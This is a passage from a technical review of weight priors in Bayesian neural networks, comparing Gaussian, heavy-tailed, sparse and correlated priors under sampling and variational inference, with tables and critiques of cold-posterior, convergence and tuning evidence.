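| CNN, MNIST | Gaussian (plain or correlated) | Gaussian (plain or correlated) | Gaussian (plain or correlated) |
| CNN, FashionMNIST | Gaussian (plain or correlated) | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian (plain or correlated) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Correlated Gaussian, at low temperatures | Correlated Gaussian, at low temperatures |

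### Fully connected networks

In the FCNNs, the Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower error and NLL than the Gaussian on both datasets and at every temperature, except for the Student-t on MNIST at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues call the improvement at $T=1$ considerable. Cooling improved the Gaussian networks, which is the cold posterior effect, but it didn't help the heavy-tailed ones and sometimes hurt them. Temperatures above 1 generally didn't help any prior, so the heavy-tailed networks did best at about $T=1$, as Bayesian theory predicts.

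The ranking of the priors was the same with sigmoid and tanh units, with two to four layers, and with prior variances four times larger or smaller. The variance check matters most, because a badly chosen Gaussian variance would otherwise be the simplest explanation for the result.

Their explanation is that a Gaussian prior stops the posterior from giving much probability to weights like those that SGD finds. This is plausible because, under the He rule, a weight of 0.5 in the first layer of the FCNN is about ten standard deviations from zero. Relative to a weight of zero, it lowers the log prior by 49 under the Gaussian, 14 under the Laplace and 9 under the Student-t. A first-layer filter in the CNN has only nine inputs, so its prior standard deviation is 0.47. There, a weight of 0.5 lowers the log prior by 0.6 under the Gaussian and 1.5 under either heavy-tailed prior, so the Gaussian penalizes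 it least. This probably explains only part of why the two architectures behave differently, because the CNN's second layer has 576 inputs per unit and a prior almost as narrow as the FCNN's.

Heavy tails improved NLL on MNIST but worsened calibration. NLL was measured on upright digits and calibration on rotated ones, so a prior can easily do well on one and badly on the other. The two metrics can also rank models differently on the same images. Suppose a two-class model is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its NLL is 0.50. A second model that is always 90% confident and right 98% of the time has a calibration error of eight percentage points but an NLL of 0.15, and almost anyone would prefer to use it.

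Almost all the Bayesian networks beat ordinary SGD on NLL, calibration and OOD detection. SGD was often competitive with some of the priors on test error, so the Bayesian networks offer less benefit to someone who cares only about accuracy.

The FCNN evidence has two gaps. The log prior hadn't fully converged in the Student-t chains, with an R-hat of 1.10. Also, first-layer weights in the SGD-trained FCNN were correlated between neighbouring pixels, but Fortuin and colleagues tried correlated priors only in convolutional networks. A correlated Gaussian prior might have performed closer to the heavy-tailed priors in the FCNN.

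### Convolutional networks and correlated priors

At $T=1$ all the priors performed about equally in these small CNNs, so a modeller who stays at that temperature has little reason to prefer either Gaussian or heavy-tailed priors. Heavy tails look worse in the table because, as the temperature fell, the Gaussian networks improved and the heavy-tailed ones deteriorated. At very low temperatures the sampled weights lie close to a MAP estimate, so the results there mostly compare weight decay with the L1 and logarithmic penalties, and weight decay performed better.

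So the absence of a cold posterior effect isn't always an improvement. Heavy tails removed the effect in the FCNNs by improving predictions at $T=1$, but in the CNNs they removed it by making the cooled predictions worse.

Fortuin and colleagues designed the correlated prior after seeing that neighbouring weights in trained convolutional filters tend to be similar. Weights in different filters are independent, and two weights in the same filter have covariance

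$$\operatorname{cov}(w_j,w_{j'})=\sigma^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(j,j')}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between their positions. They set $\lambda$ to one pixel. In a $3\times3$ filter, adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, diagonal neighbours 0.24, and opposite corners 0.06.

These correlations look small, but their effects accumulate across a filter's nine weights. The filter's response to a patch of uniform brightness is the sum of those weights, and the correlations make its variance 2.8 times as large as with independent weights. For a checkerboard pattern, where the signs alternate, the variance is 0.47 times as large. The prior therefore favours filters that respond to smooth patterns over filters that respond to pixel-level noise, with a variance ratio of about six. Independent weights do not produce this bias, whatever the shape of their tails.

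There is also a theoretical argument for correlated weights. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, which is a large part of why such networks do well on photographs. In the limit of infinitely many filters with independent weights, this sharing has no effect. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Mark van der Wilk showed in 2021 that spatially correlated weights prevent this and improve performance.

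The correlated prior improved on the plain Gaussian in both the CNNs and the ResNet. The improvement was small except in the ResNet at low temperatures, where the correlated prior was also well ahead of all the others on calibration and OOD detection. This strengthened the cold posterior effect in the ResNet. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that ResNets overfit at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior limits the damage. The heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect in the ResNet but gave worse predictions.

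The ResNet chains mixed poorly under every prior, so these rankings are less certain than those for the smaller networks. Without augmentation, the correlated prior had the best R-hat for the log prior, 1.20 compared with 1.23 to 1.40 for the others. Fortuin and colleagues count this in its favour, arguing that a good prior produces a posterior close to itself, which is easy to sample. This is weak evidence, because a prior strong enough to outweigh the data would also produce a posterior close to itself.

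The comparison didn't include a prior with both heavy tails and correlated weights, so it leaves open whether heavy tails would bring any further benefit once the weights are correlated. A simple prior of this kind gives each filter a single inverse-gamma variance and makes its weights correlated Gaussians given that variance. Each weight then has a Student-t distribution, and neighbouring weights are still correlated.

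Among the convolutional networks, lowering the temperature improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also worsened OOD detection in the CNNs but improved it in the ResNet. Tuning the temperature for accuracy may therefore produce worse uncertainty estimates.

### Regression on small datasets

Fortuin and colleagues also tested nine standard UCI regression datasets, using an FCNN with 64-unit hidden layers. They computed gradients on the full training set, ran 30,000 epochs on the four smallest datasets and 3,000 on the others, and discarded runs that diverged. The table gives the median squared error at $T=1$.

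| Dataset | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| Concrete | 0.802 | 0.963 | 0.729 |
| Energy | 0.00071 | 0.00076 | 0.00150 |
| Kin8nm | 1.520 | 0.977 | 0.958 |
| Naval | 1.147 | 1.241 | 1.679 |
| Power | 0.287 | 0.156 | 0.149 |
| Protein | 1.297 | 1.151 | 1.259 |
| Wine | 0.618 | 0.675 | 0.604 |
| Yacht | 0.00056 | 0.00061 | 0.00060 |

The Student-t was best on four datasets, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. Fortuin and colleagues conclude that the choice among these three priors doesn't matter much here.

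Alternatively, the experiment may be inconclusive, because R-hat values of 1.5 to 2.5 mean that the chains hadn't converged. The errors also suggest this. They make sense only if the targets have unit variance, in which case a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1. All three priors do worse than that on Naval and Protein, and the best of them barely beats it on Kin8nm. Yet neural networks can learn such data. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, HMC with a Gaussian prior on a smaller network matched or beat every competing method on five UCI datasets, including Naval, where it needed a step size 20 times smaller than on the others. Fortuin and colleagues' chains had probably not reached the posterior on the larger datasets, so the differences between priors on those datasets mostly reflect the sampler.

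Cooling never helped, as $T=1$ was best on all nine datasets. This finding is more robust because it doesn't depend on ranking the priors.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on film reviews

Izmailov and co-authors used full-batch HMC, a much more accurate sampler, to compare priors. Their network, a CNN-LSTM with convolutional and recurrent layers, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. With a prior variance of 1/40, a single posterior sample took almost 25,000 leapfrog steps.

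The experiment compared a Gaussian prior with variance 1/40, a logistic prior with the same variance, and a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160. It used one chain of 80 samples for each prior.

| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior is best in every column, but by very little. Its accuracy lead over the Gaussian is about 75 of the 25,000 reviews in the standard IMDB test set. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of the reviews, the net difference due to chance has a standard deviation of about 35 reviews. If that share is 10%, the standard deviation is 50. The lead is therefore about 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, before allowing for randomness in the chains.

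That randomness is probably just as large. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points across three HMC chains with the same Gaussian prior, each three times as long as these. The lead on IMDB is 0.3 points. The gaps in ECE, at most 0.005, come from the same reviews and the same short chains. A second run with the Gaussian prior could easily reverse the order.

The study is also a mild test of heavy tails. The logistic density has exponential tails like the Laplace but a rounded top, and its kurtosis is 4.2, compared with 3 for the Gaussian and 6 for the Laplace. It puts 0.14% of weights beyond four standard deviations, less than half the Laplace's share. The mixture has Gaussian tails, and its narrower component makes its overall variance smaller than that of the other two priors. None of the priors in the study has power-law tails. Fortuin and colleagues cite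 the study as showing slight improvements from heavy-tailed priors, which is a generous reading of its results.

Izmailov and co-authors conclude more broadly that the architecture matters more than the weight prior. They argue that the prior over functions is what counts, and that the network's structure determines most of it. Most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior, and on IMDB the prior dominated the posterior density. Changing the prior's shape must therefore have changed the distribution of most weights, yet the predictions hardly changed, which supports their argument. It also fits the theory of wide networks, in which the shape of the weight distribution stops mattering once a unit sums enough independent weights of finite variance.

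The prior had a small effect on one text task, but they varied only the prior in these experiments, so the claim that architecture has a large effect is based on general experience. Fortuin and colleagues' results support a somewhat different version of the claim, since the best prior in their experiments depended on the architecture.

The Gaussian prior's scale made little difference either. Izmailov and co-authors varied its variance on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, using chains of 40 samples. Too small a variance hurt performance, but a wide range of larger values worked well, and every value they tried beat ordinary SGD. They suggest that a wide prior makes each sampled network extremely confident, so beyond some width its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1 and can't change much. The average can still have sensible confidence because the networks disagree. For some CIFAR-10 images, the probability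 of the true label moved back and forth between nearly 0 and nearly 1 along the chain.

The HMC runs also help to judge Fortuin and colleagues' sampler. On CIFAR-10, one HMC chain predicted the same class as the other two chains on 94.0% of test images. A minibatch sampler with a cyclical learning rate matched HMC on 92.7%. The preconditioned version, which is closest to what Fortuin and colleagues used, matched on 91.0%, and its accuracy was 87.5% compared with 89.6% for HMC. Fortuin and colleagues describe this as high fidelity to the true posterior, while Izmailov and co-authors stress that the predictive distributions are distinct. The sampler's two-point loss in accuracy is several times larger than any gap between priors on IMDB, so a prior could perform better in the ResNet because it suits the sampler.

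### Sampling studies since 2025

The largest reported gain from a heavy-tailed prior comes from Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They compared a Gaussian prior with a horseshoe on MNIST at $T=1$, without data augmentation, using an FCNN with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They were mainly testing a sampler that shortens its steps where the gradient is large, so they ran both priors with a fixed step size and with an adaptive one, averaging the results over five runs.

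| Prior | Step size | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fixed | 95.23% | 0.192 | 5.72% |
| Gaussian | Adaptive | 95.25% | 0.193 | 5.76% |
| Horseshoe | Fixed | 98.03% | 0.086 | 3.64% |
| Horseshoe | Adaptive | 98.12% | 0.080 | 3.49% |

The horseshoe prior cut misclassified digits from about 477 to 197 out of 10,000 and more than halved the NLL. These gaps are many times larger than the confidence intervals. The adaptive step size helped only with the horseshoe, and only slightly, which suggests that the prior's narrow spike at zero hindered the ordinary sampler.

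The direction of this result agrees with Fortuin and colleagues, but the size of the gap probably depends as much on the Gaussian baseline as on the horseshoe. The baseline's accuracy of 95.2% is low for a network this large. In the work on sticky samplers, a dense Gaussian-prior network with 256 units per layer reached 97.6% on MNIST. Rajpal and colleagues don't report the variance of their Gaussian prior. If it were 1, the first-layer weights would have a standard deviation about 20 times what the He rule gives, and much of the gap would come from the prior's scale. The horseshoe is far less sensitive to scale because most of its weights lie near zero even when its tails are wide.

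The Gaussian networks have an ECE of 5.7% and an error rate of 4.8%, and the horseshoe networks have 3.6% and 2.0%. A network that is overconfident at every level of confidence can't have an ECE above its error rate, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. Both averages must therefore be underconfident on some of the images, whereas neural networks are usually overconfident. An overly spread-out posterior would produce this underconfidence, and cooling would reduce it. The horseshoe seems to have reduced the posterior's spread without fully correcting it.

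In the much smaller networks that Arnstad and colleagues tested, the sparse priors also had a better NLL than the Gaussian prior, and this advantage faded as the data grew. On the abalone data with 20% of the training examples, the NLL was 2.43 for the Gaussian and 2.23 for all three sparse priors. With all of the training examples, it was 2.10 for the Gaussian and about 2.09 for the sparse priors.

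Besides having different tails, the sparse priors learn their overall scale from the data, starting from a guess that four inputs matter. That guess is close for the Friedman function, where five inputs matter. Some of the gain on small datasets may come from this extra information.

On the breast cancer data, the sparse priors had a lower NLL than the Gaussian (0.094 to 0.101, compared with 0.129) but a slightly higher ECE. The test set has only 114 cases, so the gap in NLL totals between three and four units of log-probability, which is about what a single tumour adds when its correct label gets a probability of 2% to 4%.

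They also attacked these classifiers with small changes to the inputs, chosen to increase the loss. The table shows how often none of the sampled networks changed their predictions and how often all of them did.

| Prior | No network changed | All networks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58% | 15% |
| Regularised horseshoe | 58% | 2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 63% | 3% |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 76% | 3% |

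The sparse priors were clearly better at avoiding the worst outcome. A network that relies on fewer inputs gives an attacker fewer ways to change its output, which would explain the result. However, one small dataset with 30 features is weak evidence for robustness in general.

The missing experiment would use an accurate sampler to compare Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors of equal variance on an image classifier. Better samplers make this more practical. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from the members of a deep ensemble and uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations. It predicted better and ran faster than a NUTS-based alternative. The paper didn't investigate alternative priors, which it lists as a possible enhancement, and the method is still limited on large datasets.

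## Do heavy tails still matter under cheaper approximations?

Under approximations that need far less computation than sampling, replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace, Student-t or Cauchy prior makes little difference to a convolutional image classifier. The choice of approximation and the temperature matter much more. There is less evidence about fully connected networks, where heavy tails gave the clearest gains under sampling.

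### Seven approximations and four priors

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest test, pairing Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with each of seven inference methods, which fall into four groups. They trained CNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. For each combination, they varied the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ and averaged the results over three random seeds.

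- Bayes by Backprop and IVON are both forms of MFVI. Bayes by Backprop uses ordinary gradient steps, and IVON uses an update that resembles the Adam optimiser.
- The linearised Laplace approximation predicts with a first-order expansion of the network around the MAP estimate.
- Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) train several networks at once, called particles, and push them apart in weight space.
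- Function-space versions of SVGD and WGD push the particles' predictions apart instead, because two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

For each method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped across the temperature range, and no prior had a consistent advantage. NLL, ECE and the root Brier score (based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities) showed the same pattern. The clearest exception was WGD on FashionMNIST, where the prior curves separated somewhat, but the differences between priors were much smaller than those between methods.

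| Method | Benefit from cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Pronounced | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Varies | Close to MFVI on accuracy, strong on NLL, poor on ECE |
| SVGD, WGD | Weak | Often matches or beats SGD with weight decay |
| Function-space SVGD, WGD | Slightly stronger | Often matches or beats SGD with weight decay |

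The particle methods' update rule suggests why temperature matters less to them. WGD moves particle $i$ by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\Big[\frac1T\nabla\log p(w_i\mid\mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_jk(w_i,w_j)}\Big],\qquad k(w,w')=e^{-\|w-w'\|^2/h}.$$

The first term moves the particle towards higher log posterior, and the second pushes it away from its neighbours. Cooling strengthens only the first term, so a particle method at very low temperature is practically a deep ensemble of MAP estimates, which tends to predict well anyway.

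Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then consider the prior. They suggest starting with WGD or its function-space version at a low temperature.

### How much the design can detect

All the networks were convolutional, so the study doesn't retest the gains that Fortuin and colleagues found in FCNNs. Its result at $T=1$ is also consistent with their sampling results, in which the priors performed about equally in small CNNs at that temperature.

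The two studies disagree at low temperatures. In the sampled CNNs, cooling helped the Gaussian prior and hurt the heavy-tailed ones, but under the approximations that need less compute, the curves for the different priors stayed close together. The inference method or the scale of the priors could explain the difference. Fortuin and colleagues scaled their priors by the He rule, which gave the second convolutional layer of their CNN a prior variance of 2/576, equivalent to weight decay 288 times as strong as a standard Gaussian's.

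Cheng and colleagues kept the prior hyperparameters fixed across all experiments. This makes the comparison simple but tests each family at only one scale. If the scale is wide, no family will constrain the network much. With 50,000 training images, for example, a standard Gaussian prior adds a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.00002 to the average loss, while 0.0001 or 0.0005 is common for ResNets. The Cauchy prior can't be matched to the others by variance because it has no variance.

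They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size separately for every combination of method, dataset, prior and temperature, using grids of 8 to 18 settings. This made the comparison fair to each prior, but a different learning rate may also have compensated for a worse prior. They picked the settings with the best validation accuracy, which makes the NLL and ECE results less reliable. They attribute spikes in the Laplace approximation's NLL and ECE curves to this choice.

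With only three seeds, the averages of two priors with similar variation between seeds must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations for a single comparison to be significant at the 5% level. The overlap across three datasets and many methods makes a large effect of the prior unlikely, but it can't rule out small ones. The study also has no test on unfamiliar images, where weights that the training data leave undetermined would matter most.

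### Mean-field inference in a ResNet

In an appendix, Fortuin and colleagues had already repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with MFVI, using ResNet-20, data augmentation and five runs per setting. They trained for 1,000 epochs and averaged the predictions of ten weight samples at test time. The choice of prior had little effect, and MFVI did far worse than sampling on every measure except calibration.

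In place of a temperature, they varied a factor $\lambda$ on the divergence term:

$$E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ gives a target proportional to $p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/\lambda}\,p(w)$. Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, whereas lowering $T$ sharpens both. A Student-t prior therefore keeps its heavy tails at any $\lambda$, so cooling the priors until they all look Gaussian can't explain the similar results at low $\lambda$.

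Performance was particularly bad at $\lambda=1$. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that the mean-field assumption is responsible, because changing the prior has little effect on a poor approximation to the posterior. They left a full investigation to later work.

### Why a factorised posterior mutes the prior

A factorised Gaussian posterior can't reproduce a prior's heavy tail. It also makes predictions too uncertain on inputs similar to the training data, and changing the prior often can't come close to correcting this.

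Odgers and colleagues proved this for linear regression with a Gaussian prior. With prior variance $\sigma^2$ and noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the mean-field variance of weight $j$ is

$$v_j^2=\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}+\frac1{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_n x_{nj}^2\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is the exact variance of that weight if all the others were known. The resulting error in predictions can grow with the number of weights.

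Suppose all 100 training inputs are the same vector, with $P$ entries of $1/\sqrt P$, and the prior and the noise both have variance 1. Then $v_j^2=1/(1+100/P)$, which is also the variance of the prediction at that input. The exact variance is $1/101$ for every $P$.

| Number of weights | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance | Temperature that matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
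| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.011 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field prediction is almost as uncertain as if the model had seen no data. Odgers and colleagues proved that as $P$ grows to infinity, the prediction doesn't improve on the prior at all, provided the length of the input vectors stays fixed so that each weight receives less and less information.

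The calculation suggests why the prior's shape is hard to see under MFVI. When each weight receives little information, its fitted Gaussian is close to the best Gaussian approximation of the prior. At unit prior variance, that approximation has variance 1 for the Gaussian prior, 0.79 for the Laplace and 0.53 for the Student-t with $\nu=3$. Switching to the Student-t therefore has about the same effect as cooling to $T=0.53$, which barely reduces the error, since correcting it with 1,024 weights takes a temperature of about 0.01.

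A prior that switches off whole units has a different effect, because those units stop adding noise to the predictions. This may be why the horseshoe prior beat the Gaussian prior in Ghosh and Doshi-Velez's fully connected MNIST networks, even though both had factorised posteriors.

MFVI can't be too uncertain for every input. Along the principal axes of the exact posterior, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages exactly 1. To see this, let $\Sigma$ be the exact covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\delta_q$ and eigenvectors $u_q$, and let $S$ be the mean-field one. Then

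$$\frac1P\sum_q\frac{u_q^\top S\,u_q}{\delta_q}=\frac1P\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}S\big)=\frac1P\sum_j(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}\,v_j^2=1,$$

because $v_j^2=1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$. If MFVI is too uncertain in one direction, it must be too confident in others. In the example with two weights, the ratio is 1.98 along the data and 0.02 at right angles to it.

On regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, Odgers and colleagues found that the temperature best matching the exact posterior was below 1 for ordinary test points and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones. The low temperatures that do well in Cheng and colleagues' experiments might therefore make a network overconfident on unfamiliar images.

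The proofs cover linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is more limited. In a small illustration, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks on the same sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker et al., 2022) proves that MFVI fails to model the data at all in wide fully connected networks with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation. Tanh is odd, meaning that $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, but ReLU isn't, so the theorem doesn't cover most image classifiers.

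In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022), Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues trace part of the underfitting to weight changes that leave the likelihood unchanged. For instance, swapping two hidden units gives a second posterior peak that is just as high. An independent Gaussian for each weight can't represent both peaks well, and this problem remains with any of the usual independent priors.

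### Keeping Student-t weights in the posterior

One could instead choose a heavy-tailed approximation. In *From Overfitting to Reliability*, Amirkhanian and Huber (2025) use Student-t distributions for both the prior and the posterior of the weights, and update them in closed form after each training example, without gradients.

We can learn little about heavy tails from these results. The weight distribution starts with $\nu=12$ degrees of freedom, where the kurtosis is only 3.75, and each example adds one more, so the distribution is practically Gaussian after a few hundred examples.

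Amirkhanian and Huber tested starting values of 12, 20, 30, 50 and 75 for $\nu$ on six small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The heaviest tails, at $\nu=12$, gave the best NLL on two datasets and the worst on three. TAGI, a Gaussian method that theirs generalises, had a lower root mean squared error than their method on all six.

Their method did perform much better than TAGI on rescaled inputs. When they doubled the test inputs of the Naval dataset, their method's NLL was 0.67, compared with 341 for TAGI. But they didn't vary $\nu$ in the tests on shifted data, so the heavy tails may not explain the difference.

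### Student-t priors on functions

Hao and Kuruoglu (2026), in *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Student’s t Priors*, report more favourable results. Their method penalises the network's outputs as well as its weights. At each training step, it takes 32 "context" images from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 when training on CIFAR-10. If $f$ is the vector of one class's outputs on these images, the penalty is

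$$\frac{\nu+32}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{f^\top K^{-1}f}{\nu-2}\Big).$$

The weights have independent Student-t priors with the same $\nu$, and the approximate posterior comes from dropout, which stays on during prediction. The penalty pulls the outputs towards zero on the context images, making the network less confident about them. The matrix $K$ sets which outputs should be similar, and Hao and Kuruoglu compute it from the features of an untrained network.

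The logarithm makes the output penalty insensitive to a wrong scale. The penalty's gradient is $(\nu+32)/(\nu-2+c)$ times that of the corresponding Gaussian penalty, where $c=f^\top K^{-1}f$ is about 32 when the scale of $K$ is right. At $\nu=2.1$ this factor is 1.06 for $c=32$ and 0.011 for outputs ten times as large. The penalty adjusts to the size of all the outputs together, much as a variance shared by all of a unit's weights adjusts to the size of those weights.

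They compared the method with five baselines on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and two medical image datasets, using convolutional networks and ten runs per setting. The table includes the two most informative baselines: plain dropout and an earlier function-space method with Gaussian priors and a Gaussian approximate posterior. The OOD detection score is the AUROC, the probability that the network is more confident on a familiar image than on an unfamiliar one.

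| Training data (unfamiliar data) | Accuracy: Gaussian function-space | Accuracy: dropout | Accuracy: Student-t | AUROC: Gaussian function-space | AUROC: dropout | AUROC: Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (NotMNIST) | 99.10% | 99.32% | 99.33% | 99.99% | 96.86% | 99.96% |
| FashionMNIST (MNIST) | 90.49% | 92.29% | 92.38% | 99.63% | 81.22% | 99.70% |
| CIFAR-10 (SVHN) | 74.42% | 86.54% | 86.52% | 82.53% | 85.32% | 84.87% |
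| PathMNIST (BloodMNIST) | 86.80% | 87.69% | 87.83% | 85.85% | 71.24% | 97.29% |
| OrganAMNIST (OrganSMNIST) | 88.56% | 89.81% | 90.16% | 86.13% | 79.80% | 87.85% |

The Student-t method is clearly more accurate than the Gaussian function-space method, but plain dropout is about as accurate as the Student-t method. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian function-space method does about as badly as MFVI, which reached 74.85% accuracy. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from using dropout instead of a Gaussian approximate posterior, not from the priors.

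The gains in OOD detection depend mostly on the context images. When Hao and Kuruoglu took these from the training data instead, AUROC fell from 99.70% to 85.56% on FashionMNIST and from 97.29% to 76.23% on PathMNIST. Calibration didn't improve consistently. On FashionMNIST, the ECE was 0.038, the same as for dropout, compared with 0.013 for the Gaussian function-space method.

An ablation varied $\nu$ and included a Gaussian version of the method. The table gives part of the results for test NLL.

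| Dataset | ν = 2.1 | ν = 5 | ν = 20 | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.230 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| PathMNIST | 0.470 | 0.424 | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| OrganAMNIST | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.316 | 0.297 |

Hao and Kuruoglu conclude that Student-t priors beat Gaussian ones in most cases. The best evidence is on CIFAR-10, where the NLL at $\nu=2.1$ is lower than the Gaussian version's by about twice the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs each, this difference is unlikely to be chance. But they tried five values of $\nu$ for the Student-t and only one setting for the Gaussian, which favors the best Student-t result. The Gaussian version was better on OrganAMNIST, and among the models trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN images better than any Student-t version.

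The main results for CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST use $\nu=20$, which is close to Gaussian. Some effects of $\nu$ also look erratic. For a network trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST digits is 99.8% at $\nu=3$, 90.5% at $\nu=10$ and 99.1% at $\nu=20$. Changing the tails alone would probably produce a smoother pattern, so the other tuned settings may be responsible.

The ablation can't separate the effect of the weight prior from that of the function-space prior because $\nu$ controls both. The training objective also multiplies the weight prior's log density by the dropout rate. On CIFAR-10 that rate is 0.1, so the weight prior has a tenth of its usual strength. Testing heavy-tailed weights on their own would require a version with Student-t weights and a Gaussian penalty on the outputs.
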